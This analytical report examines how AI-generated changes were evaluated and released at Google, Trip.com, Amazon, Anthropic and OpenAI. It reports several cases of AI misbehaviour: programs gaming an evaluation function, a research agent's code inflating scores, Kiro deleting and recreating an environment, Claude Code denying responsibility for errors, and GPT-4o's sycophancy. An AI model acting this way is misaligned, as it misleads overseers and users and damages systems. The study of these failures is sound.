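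Google has not published a margin of error for the 0.7% figure or its range across clusters, and has not explained how it estimated how much capacity would have been stranded under the old rule. The method matters because NILAS has been running since early 2024, and AlphaEvolve's rule was in service by May 2024. In some pilots, NILAS reduced stranded CPU by about 3% and stranded memory by 2%. If the rollouts overlapped, a simple before-and-after comparison of the fleet would have mixed the effects of the two changes. Google may well have separated them, for example by keeping the old rule in some clusters, but readers cannot check this.

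A canary for a scheduling rule has to compare whole clusters, because two rules placing jobs on the same machines would each change the free space available to the other and make the comparison unreliable. Operators could pair clusters with similar workloads and use AlphaEvolve's rule in only one cluster of each pair. If both clusters also received NILAS, the difference between them would still show what AlphaEvolve's rule added.

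### An AI research loop for search ranking

*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes an AI "co-scientist" that improves the model behind accommodation search on a large online travel platform. Wu works at Trip.com Group. The search model predicts how likely a user is to click on or book each place to stay, and the platform uses these predictions to order the results.

In each round, the co-scientist proposes an idea, writes the code, trains a model on cloud hardware and analyses the result. It records ideas, results and code changes in shared files that it can consult in later rounds. It uses one language model for most of this work, but three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5) vote on which idea to try next and whether to keep a change. A human scientist sets the goals, settles disagreements between the models and can redirect the work.

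A single offline score guides the loop. It is the average of six values of AUC ("area under the curve"), a standard measure of how well a model orders things. The AUC for clicks is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen clicked result a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and always ranking clicked results higher gives 1. The six values cover three kinds of user behaviour (clicks and two measures of bookings or similar "conversions") in two kinds of search, over seven days of data not used to train the models.

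Wu and Hsieh multiply differences in AUC by 100 and write them as percentages. A gain of 0.201% therefore means the average AUC rose by 0.00201, which is about 201 more correctly ordered pairs in every 100,000.

| Version | Main change | Gain over V1 |
|---|---|---:|
| V1 | Older model that averages each history of user behaviour | 0.000% |
| V2 | Human-designed transformer that reads five separate histories | +0.118% |
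| V3.0 | V2 with position information and a new way of combining items | +0.071% |
| V3.1 | Transformer that reads the five histories as one long sequence | +0.068% |
| V3.2 | V3.1 with a lower learning rate | +0.159% |
| V3.3 | Labels showing which history each item came from | +0.179% |
| V3.4 | Information about time | +0.181% |
| V3.5 | Learning rate that changes in four phases | +0.201% |

The AI loop produced everything after V2, adding 0.083 points to the 0.118 from the human design. It took about a week, compared with about a month for V2, but used roughly 1,650 GPU-hours instead of 150. The comparison is not entirely fair to the humans, because the AI loop used infrastructure they built during that month.

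### The learning-rate correction

V3.1 initially scored +0.068%, well below V2, which suggested that joining the histories into one sequence was a mistake. The co-scientist tested whether the problem might instead be the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights and might be too high for the new design. Cutting the rate to one fifth after half of the training data raised the gain to +0.159%, ahead of V2.

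Wu and Hsieh suggest that a team spending the full time on each experiment might have abandoned the design at V3.1. Quick experiments made it practical to check whether the design or an inherited setting was at fault.

However, the correction does not show how much of the improvement over V2 came from the joined sequence. V3.2 differs from V2 in both its design and its learning rate, and Wu and Hsieh do not report training V2 at the lower rate, which might have improved it too. Training both designs at both rates would separate the two effects and require one more training run.

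The scores also come from single training runs, so we don't know how much they would vary with different random seeds. If repeated runs of the same version had a standard deviation of 0.01 on the table's scale, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. The AI loop's total gain of 0.083 would be almost six times that and very unlikely to be noise, but the gain of 0.020 from V3.4 to V3.5 would be only 1.4 times that and could be noise. With a standard deviation of 0.03 per run, even the total gain would be borderline. Wu and Hsieh already treat the 0.002 gain from V3.3 to V3.4 as too small to interpret.

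The loop also used its score to decide which changes to keep, so selection may have inflated the best version's score. Wu and Hsieh report no final test on days the loop had never used.

### Bugs that raised the score

The co-scientist sometimes wrote code that raised the score but did not correctly implement the idea it was testing. For example, a bug could make the model larger without anyone noticing. The larger model might really predict clicks better, but the improvement would be credited to the wrong idea. The higher score could be accurate, unlike the scores of the AlphaEvolve programs that tricked their evaluation function. Testing on more data would not reveal the mistake, so someone has to compare the code with the description of the change. The co-scientist keeps notes on each version partly so that people can do this.

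A larger model also takes more computation to run, which AUC does not measure. Even the intended design has this problem, because every item in a sequence interacts with every other in a transformer's attention mechanism, so the work grows with the square of the sequence length. Five separate sequences of 40 items need 5 × 40² = 8,000 interactions, while one sequence of 200 needs 200² = 40,000, five times as many. Wu and Hsieh therefore say that a version with a better offline score is ready for deployment only if it is also fast enough. A shadow run could measure its response time.

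### Why the online test could not isolate the AI's change

Wu and Hsieh say that their score has tracked online performance well, and that past offline gains of about 0.1% led to increases of roughly 0.1% in the online conversion rate. That history is a good reason to test V3.5 on users, but it doesn't guarantee that V3.5 will help them. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) cites work at Netflix in which large offline gains did not carry over online because average scores hid differences between types of content. The co-scientist's score has the same weakness because it is an average of six AUC values.

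The changes from V2 to V3.5 then entered the platform's standard release process, which tests many changes together in one A/B test. The platform randomly assigns users to the old or new version, so the two groups are otherwise similar, and comparing their behavior gives an estimate of the whole bundle's effect. The test cannot separate the effects of the individual changes. If a bundle of three changes raised bookings by 0.3%, each might have contributed 0.1%, or the new ranking model might have lowered bookings by 0.1% while the other two changes together raised them by 0.4%. Wu and Hsieh therefore make no claim about V3.5's effect online. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 also combined several changes.

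A third group of users, given everything in the bundle except the AI's ranking changes, would solve the attribution problem. Comparing this group with the full-bundle group would give an estimate of what those changes added. The estimate would apply to V3.5 alongside the rest of the bundle, and the model might perform differently without those other changes.

Such tests need more visitors when effects are small, which may be one reason to bundle changes. Suppose 5% of visitors make a booking, and a change raises that rate by a relative 0.1%, to 5.005%. An 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level would require about 300 million visitors in each group. An increase of 0.1 percentage points, to 5.1%, would require about 750,000 per group. Wu and Hsieh do not say whether their 0.1% is relative or in percentage points. Some very large services do test many changes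 online. Kim and colleagues cite a YouTube system in which AI agents modify recommendation models and run on the order of 100 experiments a week.

### The stage each body of evidence justified

Google's simulator results justified a canary in a small number of clusters. The new rule had outperformed the old one on unseen workloads and could not assign a job to a machine unable to run it. Operators could also return to the old rule for new jobs, although jobs already placed might stay where they were until they finished. Deploying straight to the whole fleet would have been harder to justify, because the simulator had not been checked against live results for this rule. Once Google had measured a saving across the fleet, it had good reason to keep the rule in full deployment, but that later measurement can't be used to judge whether the rollout was cautious enough.

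The offline evidence for V3.5 justified a shadow run, and then a canary if the model was fast enough and a person had checked its code. Before the canary, the team could strengthen its evidence with little extra work by training V2 and V3.5 several times and comparing them on new days of data. The canary should differ from the incumbent only in the ranking model, or include a group that receives the other bundled changes without the new model.

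If the bundled A/B test succeeds, the platform can reasonably deploy the whole bundle, since that is what it tested. But the success would be weak evidence for giving the co-scientist more freedom. The platform still wouldn't know whether V3.5 had helped or whether the loop's offline score had correctly predicted its effect, and it would need to know both before releasing later changes based on that score.

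## AI-assisted code changes and the outages at Amazon

Google and the travel platform judged their candidates mainly by automated scores. Most software companies also ask an engineer to read and approve a change before release. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a run of outages, would require senior staff to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule and disputes much of the reporting. The public record does not show that an AI-generated change caused the largest outage.

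### The AWS disruption of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing arm. In mid-December 2025, its Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro's solution was reportedly to "delete and recreate the environment". According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

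Employees also told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would.

Amazon confirms the interruption but blames user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access.

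The two accounts agree that someone had too much access, but differ on whether Kiro's behaviour was also a cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that does not establish whether a person would have. Comparing incident rates for changes made with and without AI tools would help answer this. In The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon said it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but it gave no data.

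The newspaper also reported a second AWS incident linked to AI tools. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not complete purchases, check their account details or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment".

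Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, then asked staff to attend a normally optional operations meeting on Tuesday 10 March. According to the Financial Times report that SoylentNews reproduced, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each fault affected a large part of the system. The note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, along with new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were not yet fully established. It did not name the incidents, so it did not link the six-hour outage to AI.

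The newspaper saw two versions of the document. According to Fortune (2026), the first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted that reference before the meeting. They may have deleted it because it was embarrassing or because it was unsupported.

In its public reply, Amazon describes the meeting as a routine review of a few unrelated outages from one week. It says only one involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code and none involved AWS. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

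Amazon's statement and the first version of the note could both be accurate, because the note covered several months and the statement covers one week. "AI-written code" is also a narrower category than "AI-generated change". If the tool advised the engineer to make a particular modification, that modification was AI-generated even though a person carried it out. Amazon has not described the advice in enough detail to determine whether it did.

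Job cuts are another possible cause. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon, which cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, disputes that the cuts increased outages.

### The disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times reported that Treadwell had told employees that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement. In a public statement, Amazon also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The report was based on internal messages, but Amazon has denied it on the record, so the rule should not be cited as established Amazon policy.

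NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required engineers to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. If these requirements applied to all changes, however they were written, they would be consistent with Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI.

In October 2026, Amazon published a revised guideline for its software engineers. It emphasizes results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*). *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces the accompanying memo, in which Amazon's engineering leaders call measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes deeply flawed. They warn that turning these measures into targets could cause harm.

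### What a reviewer can and cannot see

A reviewer usually sees the changed lines next to the old ones, a description of the change and some test results. This is often enough to notice missing error handling, a test that checks nothing or a command that deletes data. An experienced reviewer may also know that another team's billing system depends on a field the change removes.

Reviewers can therefore catch faults that automated tests miss, as the maintainers in METR's study did. But those maintainers also rejected some human-written patches that their own projects had already merged, so approval depends partly on who reviews the patch.

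Other faults depend on conditions that the code does not show. Suppose a shop's website sends a pricing service 10,000 requests per second, and an engineer adds a short, sensible-looking rule to retry each failed request up to three times. If the pricing service starts to fail every request, the website will send 40,000 requests per second, which could stop the service from recovering. To catch this fault, a reviewer would need to know how much spare capacity the service has.

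A small canary could miss this fault too. If the new rule applied to 1% of requests, the total would rise to only 10,300 per second, and only if the pricing service failed during the canary. A load test that deliberately makes the pricing service fail would be more informative.

Permissions are also easy to miss. A command to delete and rebuild an environment is harmless in a test account but can cause an outage in production, and it may look identical in both. The reviewer has to check which account the command will run in and what permissions that account has.

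Adding reviewers does not help with faults that none of them can see. Suppose 100 faulty changes include 60 with visible faults and 40 whose faults depend on live conditions. If each reviewer independently catches half of the remaining visible faults, one reviewer leaves 70 faulty changes and two leave 55, but no number of reviewers would catch the 40 that depend on live conditions. The second reviewer would probably catch fewer than the example assumes, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The fault in Claude Code's handling of idle sessions also passed human review.

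### When changes outpace reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to review at a software company that encouraged heavy AI use. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it joins the main codebase. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

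Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level, but not all of this increase was due to AI. Developers chose when to adopt the tools. After accounting for company-wide changes in each month, the main estimate was that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
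| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully, but the record does not show which ones.

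The company mostly coped by letting changes bypass human review. Among pull requests that did get a substantive review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. Requiring senior approval for every AI-assisted change would put similar pressure on fewer people. Hembree (2026), in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval unreliable when people have to give it repeatedly.

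*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of what the reported Amazon rule would require. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations and found that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

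*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the agents received more comments. The extra comments are a reason not to assume that reviewers neglect AI code.

### What flat revert rates show

In He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) declined slightly, even though people reviewed less of the code. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If AI had made each change much more likely to fail in an obvious way, the share would probably have risen.

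Even if the revert rate stays flat, failures can increase as a company merges more changes. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20, tripling its output at the same rate means 60 reverts. Users then encounter three times as many faults, although each change is as reliable as before. In the study, reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, while total pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs.

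The rate also leaves out faults nobody notices and faults engineers repair with a new change. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount. This suggests that they were busier, not that their AI code had more bugs. The researchers caution that they could not match fixes to the files the earlier changes had touched.

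Even a perfect count of reverts would give a minor display error the same weight as a six-hour outage. If a company makes 10,000 changes and reverts 200, one more revert raises the rate from 2% to 2.01%, however much damage that change did. He and colleagues had no data on incidents, so they could not determine whether the company's outages became more frequent or severe.

The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. The share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, though the researchers call the merge rate essentially flat.

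### What review adds to a staged release

Review is most valuable when even a small release could cause permanent damage. If a canary deletes the records of 1% of customers, monitoring will reveal the fault only after those records are gone. Before any command that can delete data runs in production, a person should therefore check the account and permissions it will use and approve it.

For faults that depend on load or other live systems, approval should not replace any stage of the release. Without a live test, two senior approvals provide no more evidence than a single approval about how a change will behave under heavy traffic. Good test results and a careful review can justify a canary, but expanding the release further requires observations at each stage.

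Reviewers can make those observations more useful by checking the release plan along with the code. In the pricing example, a reviewer might ask for a load test, a limit on total retries and an automatic stop if requests to the pricing service rise too quickly. These precautions would help even if the reviewer misjudged how much traffic the service could take.

Companies with too few reviewers have to decide which changes most need review. Changes that affect permissions, stored data or many systems at once are sensible priorities. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review and monitoring the code that people no longer read. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to risk, as the retry rule shows, so even changes that skip human review should go through a canary.

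Staged exposure also protects against mistakes that the author and reviewer share. In the outdated wiki incident, a second engineer might have spotted the bad advice, or might have checked the same wiki and approved it. Applying the change to a small part of the system first could have limited the damage either way.

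## Prompt and code changes in Claude Code, March to April 2026

Amazon has disclosed little about how its faulty changes reached production, but Anthropic has published a fuller account of three changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse in the spring of 2026. Claude Code is a harness that sends instructions, settings and conversation history to a Claude model. The three changes were to this harness. The model weights stayed the same, and Anthropic found no fault in the API through which other software uses the models.

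Anthropic does not say in its postmortem whether a person or an AI wrote the changes. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure covers the whole company in a later month, so it does not show who wrote a particular change in March.

| Change | In service | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (22 April for some subscribers) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
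| Caching change that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### The lower default for reasoning effort

Claude Code sends an effort setting with each request. At higher effort the model reasons for longer, which usually improves the result but takes more time and uses more of the customer's allowance. Anthropic chose high effort when it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February. Some users found that the model occasionally thought so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic made medium effort the default, initially for Max and Team subscribers, according to the release note in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*.

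Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort scored slightly lower and was much faster on most tasks, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. But a small average loss can hide a large one on difficult work. Suppose 90% of tasks are simple and succeed equally often at either setting, while success on the other 10% falls from 60% to 45%. The average success rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but for an engineer who brings only hard tasks, it falls by 15.

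Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Boris Cherny, who leads the product, replied that Anthropic had lowered the effort because users had said Claude used too many tokens, the word fragments that models process (Fortune, 2026). On the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, he added that a dialog had announced the change and let people opt out. One user answered that he had noticed only when quality collapsed, and that he lost about a day of work as a result.

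Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users kept the medium default. That is weak evidence that they preferred it, because people often leave defaults alone. Anthropic could have tested the decision more directly by randomly assigning users to each default during the same weeks and comparing how often they had to correct the agent.

The postmortem dates the reversal to 7 April. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the release that day restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for users with an API key or a cloud platform. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans who used Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 did not get it until version 2.1.117 on 22 April, according to the copy of the release note in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) also lists this change. Anthropic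 says it had resolved all three issues by 20 April, but that was two days before these subscribers received the change.

### How the caching fault discarded reasoning

A language model does not retain earlier requests, so Claude Code resends the conversation, normally including the model's earlier reasoning, whenever the user types something or a tool returns a result. Anthropic keeps a processed copy, called the prompt cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation each time. It can reuse this copy up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one, and it deletes the copy after a period of inactivity.

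Returning to a long session can therefore consume a significant share of a user's allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case that Cherny described, in which a user leaves a session containing 900,000 tokens for an hour and the next message misses the cache completely.

The change of 26 March was supposed to reduce this cost. It went wrong as follows:

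1. A session sits idle for over an hour. Its cached copy has gone, so the server will have to process the history again anyway.
2. On the next request, Claude Code tells the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning and discard the older ones. This makes the request cheaper, and there is no cached copy left to spoil.
3. Claude Code should then stop giving that instruction. Because of a bug, it repeats it on every turn until the process ends.
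4. The model continues to work, but each turn removes more of the reasoning behind its earlier actions. If the user sends a message while the agent is using a tool, that starts a new turn, and even the reasoning for the current job disappears.

Suppose the model's reasoning had established that an odd-looking function must stay because another program calls it. The function and the model's edits would still be in its context, but that reasoning would not, so the model might delete the function an hour later. Users reported that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and chose strange tools.

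The bug also worked against the purpose of the change, because removing old reasoning meant the conversation no longer matched the cached copy and the server had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

### Why the checks missed the caching fault

The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Most test sessions don't include an hour's break, and even a test that did could have missed the bug. Discarding old reasoning on the first request after the break was intended, and the mistake began on the second turn.

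A more useful test would move the program's clock forward by 61 minutes, send three messages and check that only the first carried the instruction to discard reasoning. This test would run in seconds, but someone would have to think of writing it. A canary release to people working as they normally do could reveal the problem without anyone guessing the cause, if it lasted long enough and the team compared sessions with and without a long break.

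Some users routinely work in these stale sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, had 11 open when he read the postmortem. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recently started ones.

Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages and ran only inside the company, so staff were using a slightly different system from customers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic hasn't explained how either experiment affected the bug or published how many customer sessions the bug affected.

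Afterwards, Anthropic reran its automated Code Review tool on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The bug arose from the way Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature worked together, so a reviewer looking at one repository could easily miss it. The result supports giving reviewers more context, but it covers only one known bug, and Anthropic does not report how often the same setup raises false alarms.

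### The length limit

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic says this makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and shipped the limit with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and used ablation, in which engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure what each contributed. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit in the 20 April release.

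Testing ran for several weeks but did not include the kind of task on which the line did harm. Anthropic had introduced the line to correct a tendency in Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not name the evaluation, say how many tasks it contained or give a margin of error. Reliably detecting a drop of three points can take thousands of tasks, and running many evaluations would also raise the risk of a false alarm. Both models scored lower, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing one optional line is easy, so Anthropic did not need conclusive proof before doing it.

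Ablating one line at a time can miss interactions. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing that line was enough to expose the problem, but it might not have been if another line had the same effect. If two instructions both require brevity and either is enough to cut useful work short, removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so each looks harmless. Removing related lines as a group would reveal the harm without the need to test every pair.

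InfoQ describes a Reddit user who found that the prompt contained instructions to be brief after the reversal and wrote a script to counter them. He reported an improvement, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. However, the script targeted five problems at once, and the phrases he quoted differ from the line Anthropic says it removed. His experience suggests that other instructions may deserve testing, but it does not isolate the effect of the length limit.

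### Why three changes looked like one general decline

The changes reached different users at different times. A Team subscriber on Opus 4.6 who starts a new session for every task might notice worse results from 4 March, a recovery on 7 April and another dip from 16 to 20 April. A Max subscriber who leaves sessions open overnight could also encounter the caching bug between 26 March and 10 April, and would not get high effort back until 22 April.

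On 8 April, the Team subscriber might have said that Anthropic had fixed the problem while the Max subscriber still had two faults. Someone reading both reports would have seen little to link them to any single release. Together, many such reports looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which made it tempting to blame the model.

Averages across all users could also hide the caching bug. Suppose 5% of sessions include a break of more than an hour, and the bug raises the complaint rate in those sessions from 2% to 10%. The overall complaint rate would rise only from 2% to 2.4%. Grouping sessions by idle time would show the fivefold increase among those with long breaks. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

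Customers had even less information. The release notes for 26 March mention a new prompt encouraging people who return after 75 minutes or more to clear the conversation, but not the removal of old reasoning. The notes for the 10 April version do not mention the fix. After the postmortem, Fortune (2026) reported that some users had felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that publishing the postmortem was constructive but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

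### Laurenzo's audit of session logs

In early April, before Anthropic had explained all three changes, Stella Laurenzo posted an audit of Claude Code's behaviour, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, on its GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Her audit ends with the same lines as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a report published under another engineer's account, benvanik (2026). That report says that the data are benvanik's own session logs and that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis.

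The audit covers 6,852 session files from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. It counts the agent's actions, such as reading and editing files, across 234,760 tool calls. The results suggest that the agent did less research before changing code and that the engineer had to stop it more often.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
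| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are better measures than a general impression of quality because another team can calculate them from its own logs. They also come from long sessions of real engineering work. TechRadar quotes Laurenzo as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but the published measurements come from one engineer.

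The timing does not fit Anthropic's three causes very well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the change in default effort. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only the first week of the caching bug and none of the period with the length limit. The dates therefore do not fully support InfoQ's conclusion that the symptoms closely match all three causes.

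The engineer's work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more across ten projects in early March. The earliest period is also small. Its 72 edits to unread files make up 6.2% of all edits in that period, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 in the March period. New projects may need less reading before each edit, or more agents may produce more mistakes for one person to interrupt. Comparing similar tasks on the same projects would help separate these explanations.

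The engineer wrote a script that stopped the agent from quitting early or denying responsibility for errors. The audit reports 173 interventions by the script after 8 March and none before. This comparison is one of the most widely quoted results, but it is weaker than it looks because he wrote the script after noticing the behaviour, so it wasn't running in the earlier period. Running the same phrase search on the older transcripts would give a fairer comparison.

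The audit attributes the decline to reduced reasoning and links it to a change in early March that hid reasoning from users. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display and could distort an analysis of saved logs. Hiding reasoning would not explain the drop in file reads, which are visible either way. The audit also estimates, from the length of a signature attached to each reasoning block, that reasoning had fallen by 67% before Anthropic began hiding it. If that estimate is right, hiding the text cannot have caused the initial fall.

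Cherny also pointed to adaptive thinking as a possible cause. This feature, which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, lets the model decide how long to reason. A few hours after his first reply, Cherny examined five transcripts from another user whose sessions were already set to high effort. The turns in which the model invented facts contained no reasoning, while those with extensive reasoning were correct. He said his team was investigating and suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One person reported that this brought a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the transcripts continued to get poor results.

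Anthropic's postmortem did not list adaptive thinking among the three causes. The February launch introduced both adaptive thinking and a new model, so the logs cannot show which of them mattered, or whether the new workload better explains the change.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic announced several changes to its release process:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will continue to ablate the prompt line by line.
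- New tools make prompt changes easier to review, and internal guidance tells staff to limit a change meant for one model to that model.
- More staff will use the exact version that customers receive.
- The Code Review tool will be able to examine additional repositories.
- Any change that might make the agent less intelligent will get more evaluations, a gradual rollout and a soak period, which is a fixed time at one stage before more users receive the change.

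The prompt checks address the length limit directly. Running them for each model matters because the same prompt line can help one model and harm another, as the earlier tests on Llama and Qwen showed. A gradual rollout could also have shown how users doing difficult work responded to medium effort before everyone received it.

The caching bug is a harder case because Anthropic requires the gradual rollout and soak period for changes that might reduce intelligence, and its engineers thought they were making an efficiency improvement. The extra protection applies only if someone recognizes the risk first. Any change to what the model can see of its own history should qualify, even if its purpose is to save money. Having staff use the public version would also help, but it might not have been enough here, because the display experiment hid the bug in that version as well.

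The release notes that Anthropic (2026) published between 30 October and 10 November contain no results from these new checks. Release notes seldom include such results, so their absence is not evidence that the checks failed. The notes do show that Anthropic is still working on the cost of returning to idle sessions. A feature called idle compaction summarizes a conversation of at least 200,000 tokens after the user leaves it idle. If the cached copy of the conversation has expired when the user returns, Claude Code continues from the summary. On 30 October Anthropic extended the feature to its desktop app and the code editor VS Code.

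A summary can omit requirements and decisions as well as old reasoning, so idle compaction could remove more than the March change was meant to remove. Testing idle compaction requires long conversations that pause and then continue long enough for a missing detail to affect the work.

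## A model update that passed its tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

Unlike Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, changed the model's weights. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a live test. There is no public evidence that an AI system proposed any part of it.

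### How OpenAI built the update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's postmortem, explains that engineers often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate that model for launch.

The training has two steps. The model first learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The weight on each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

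The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

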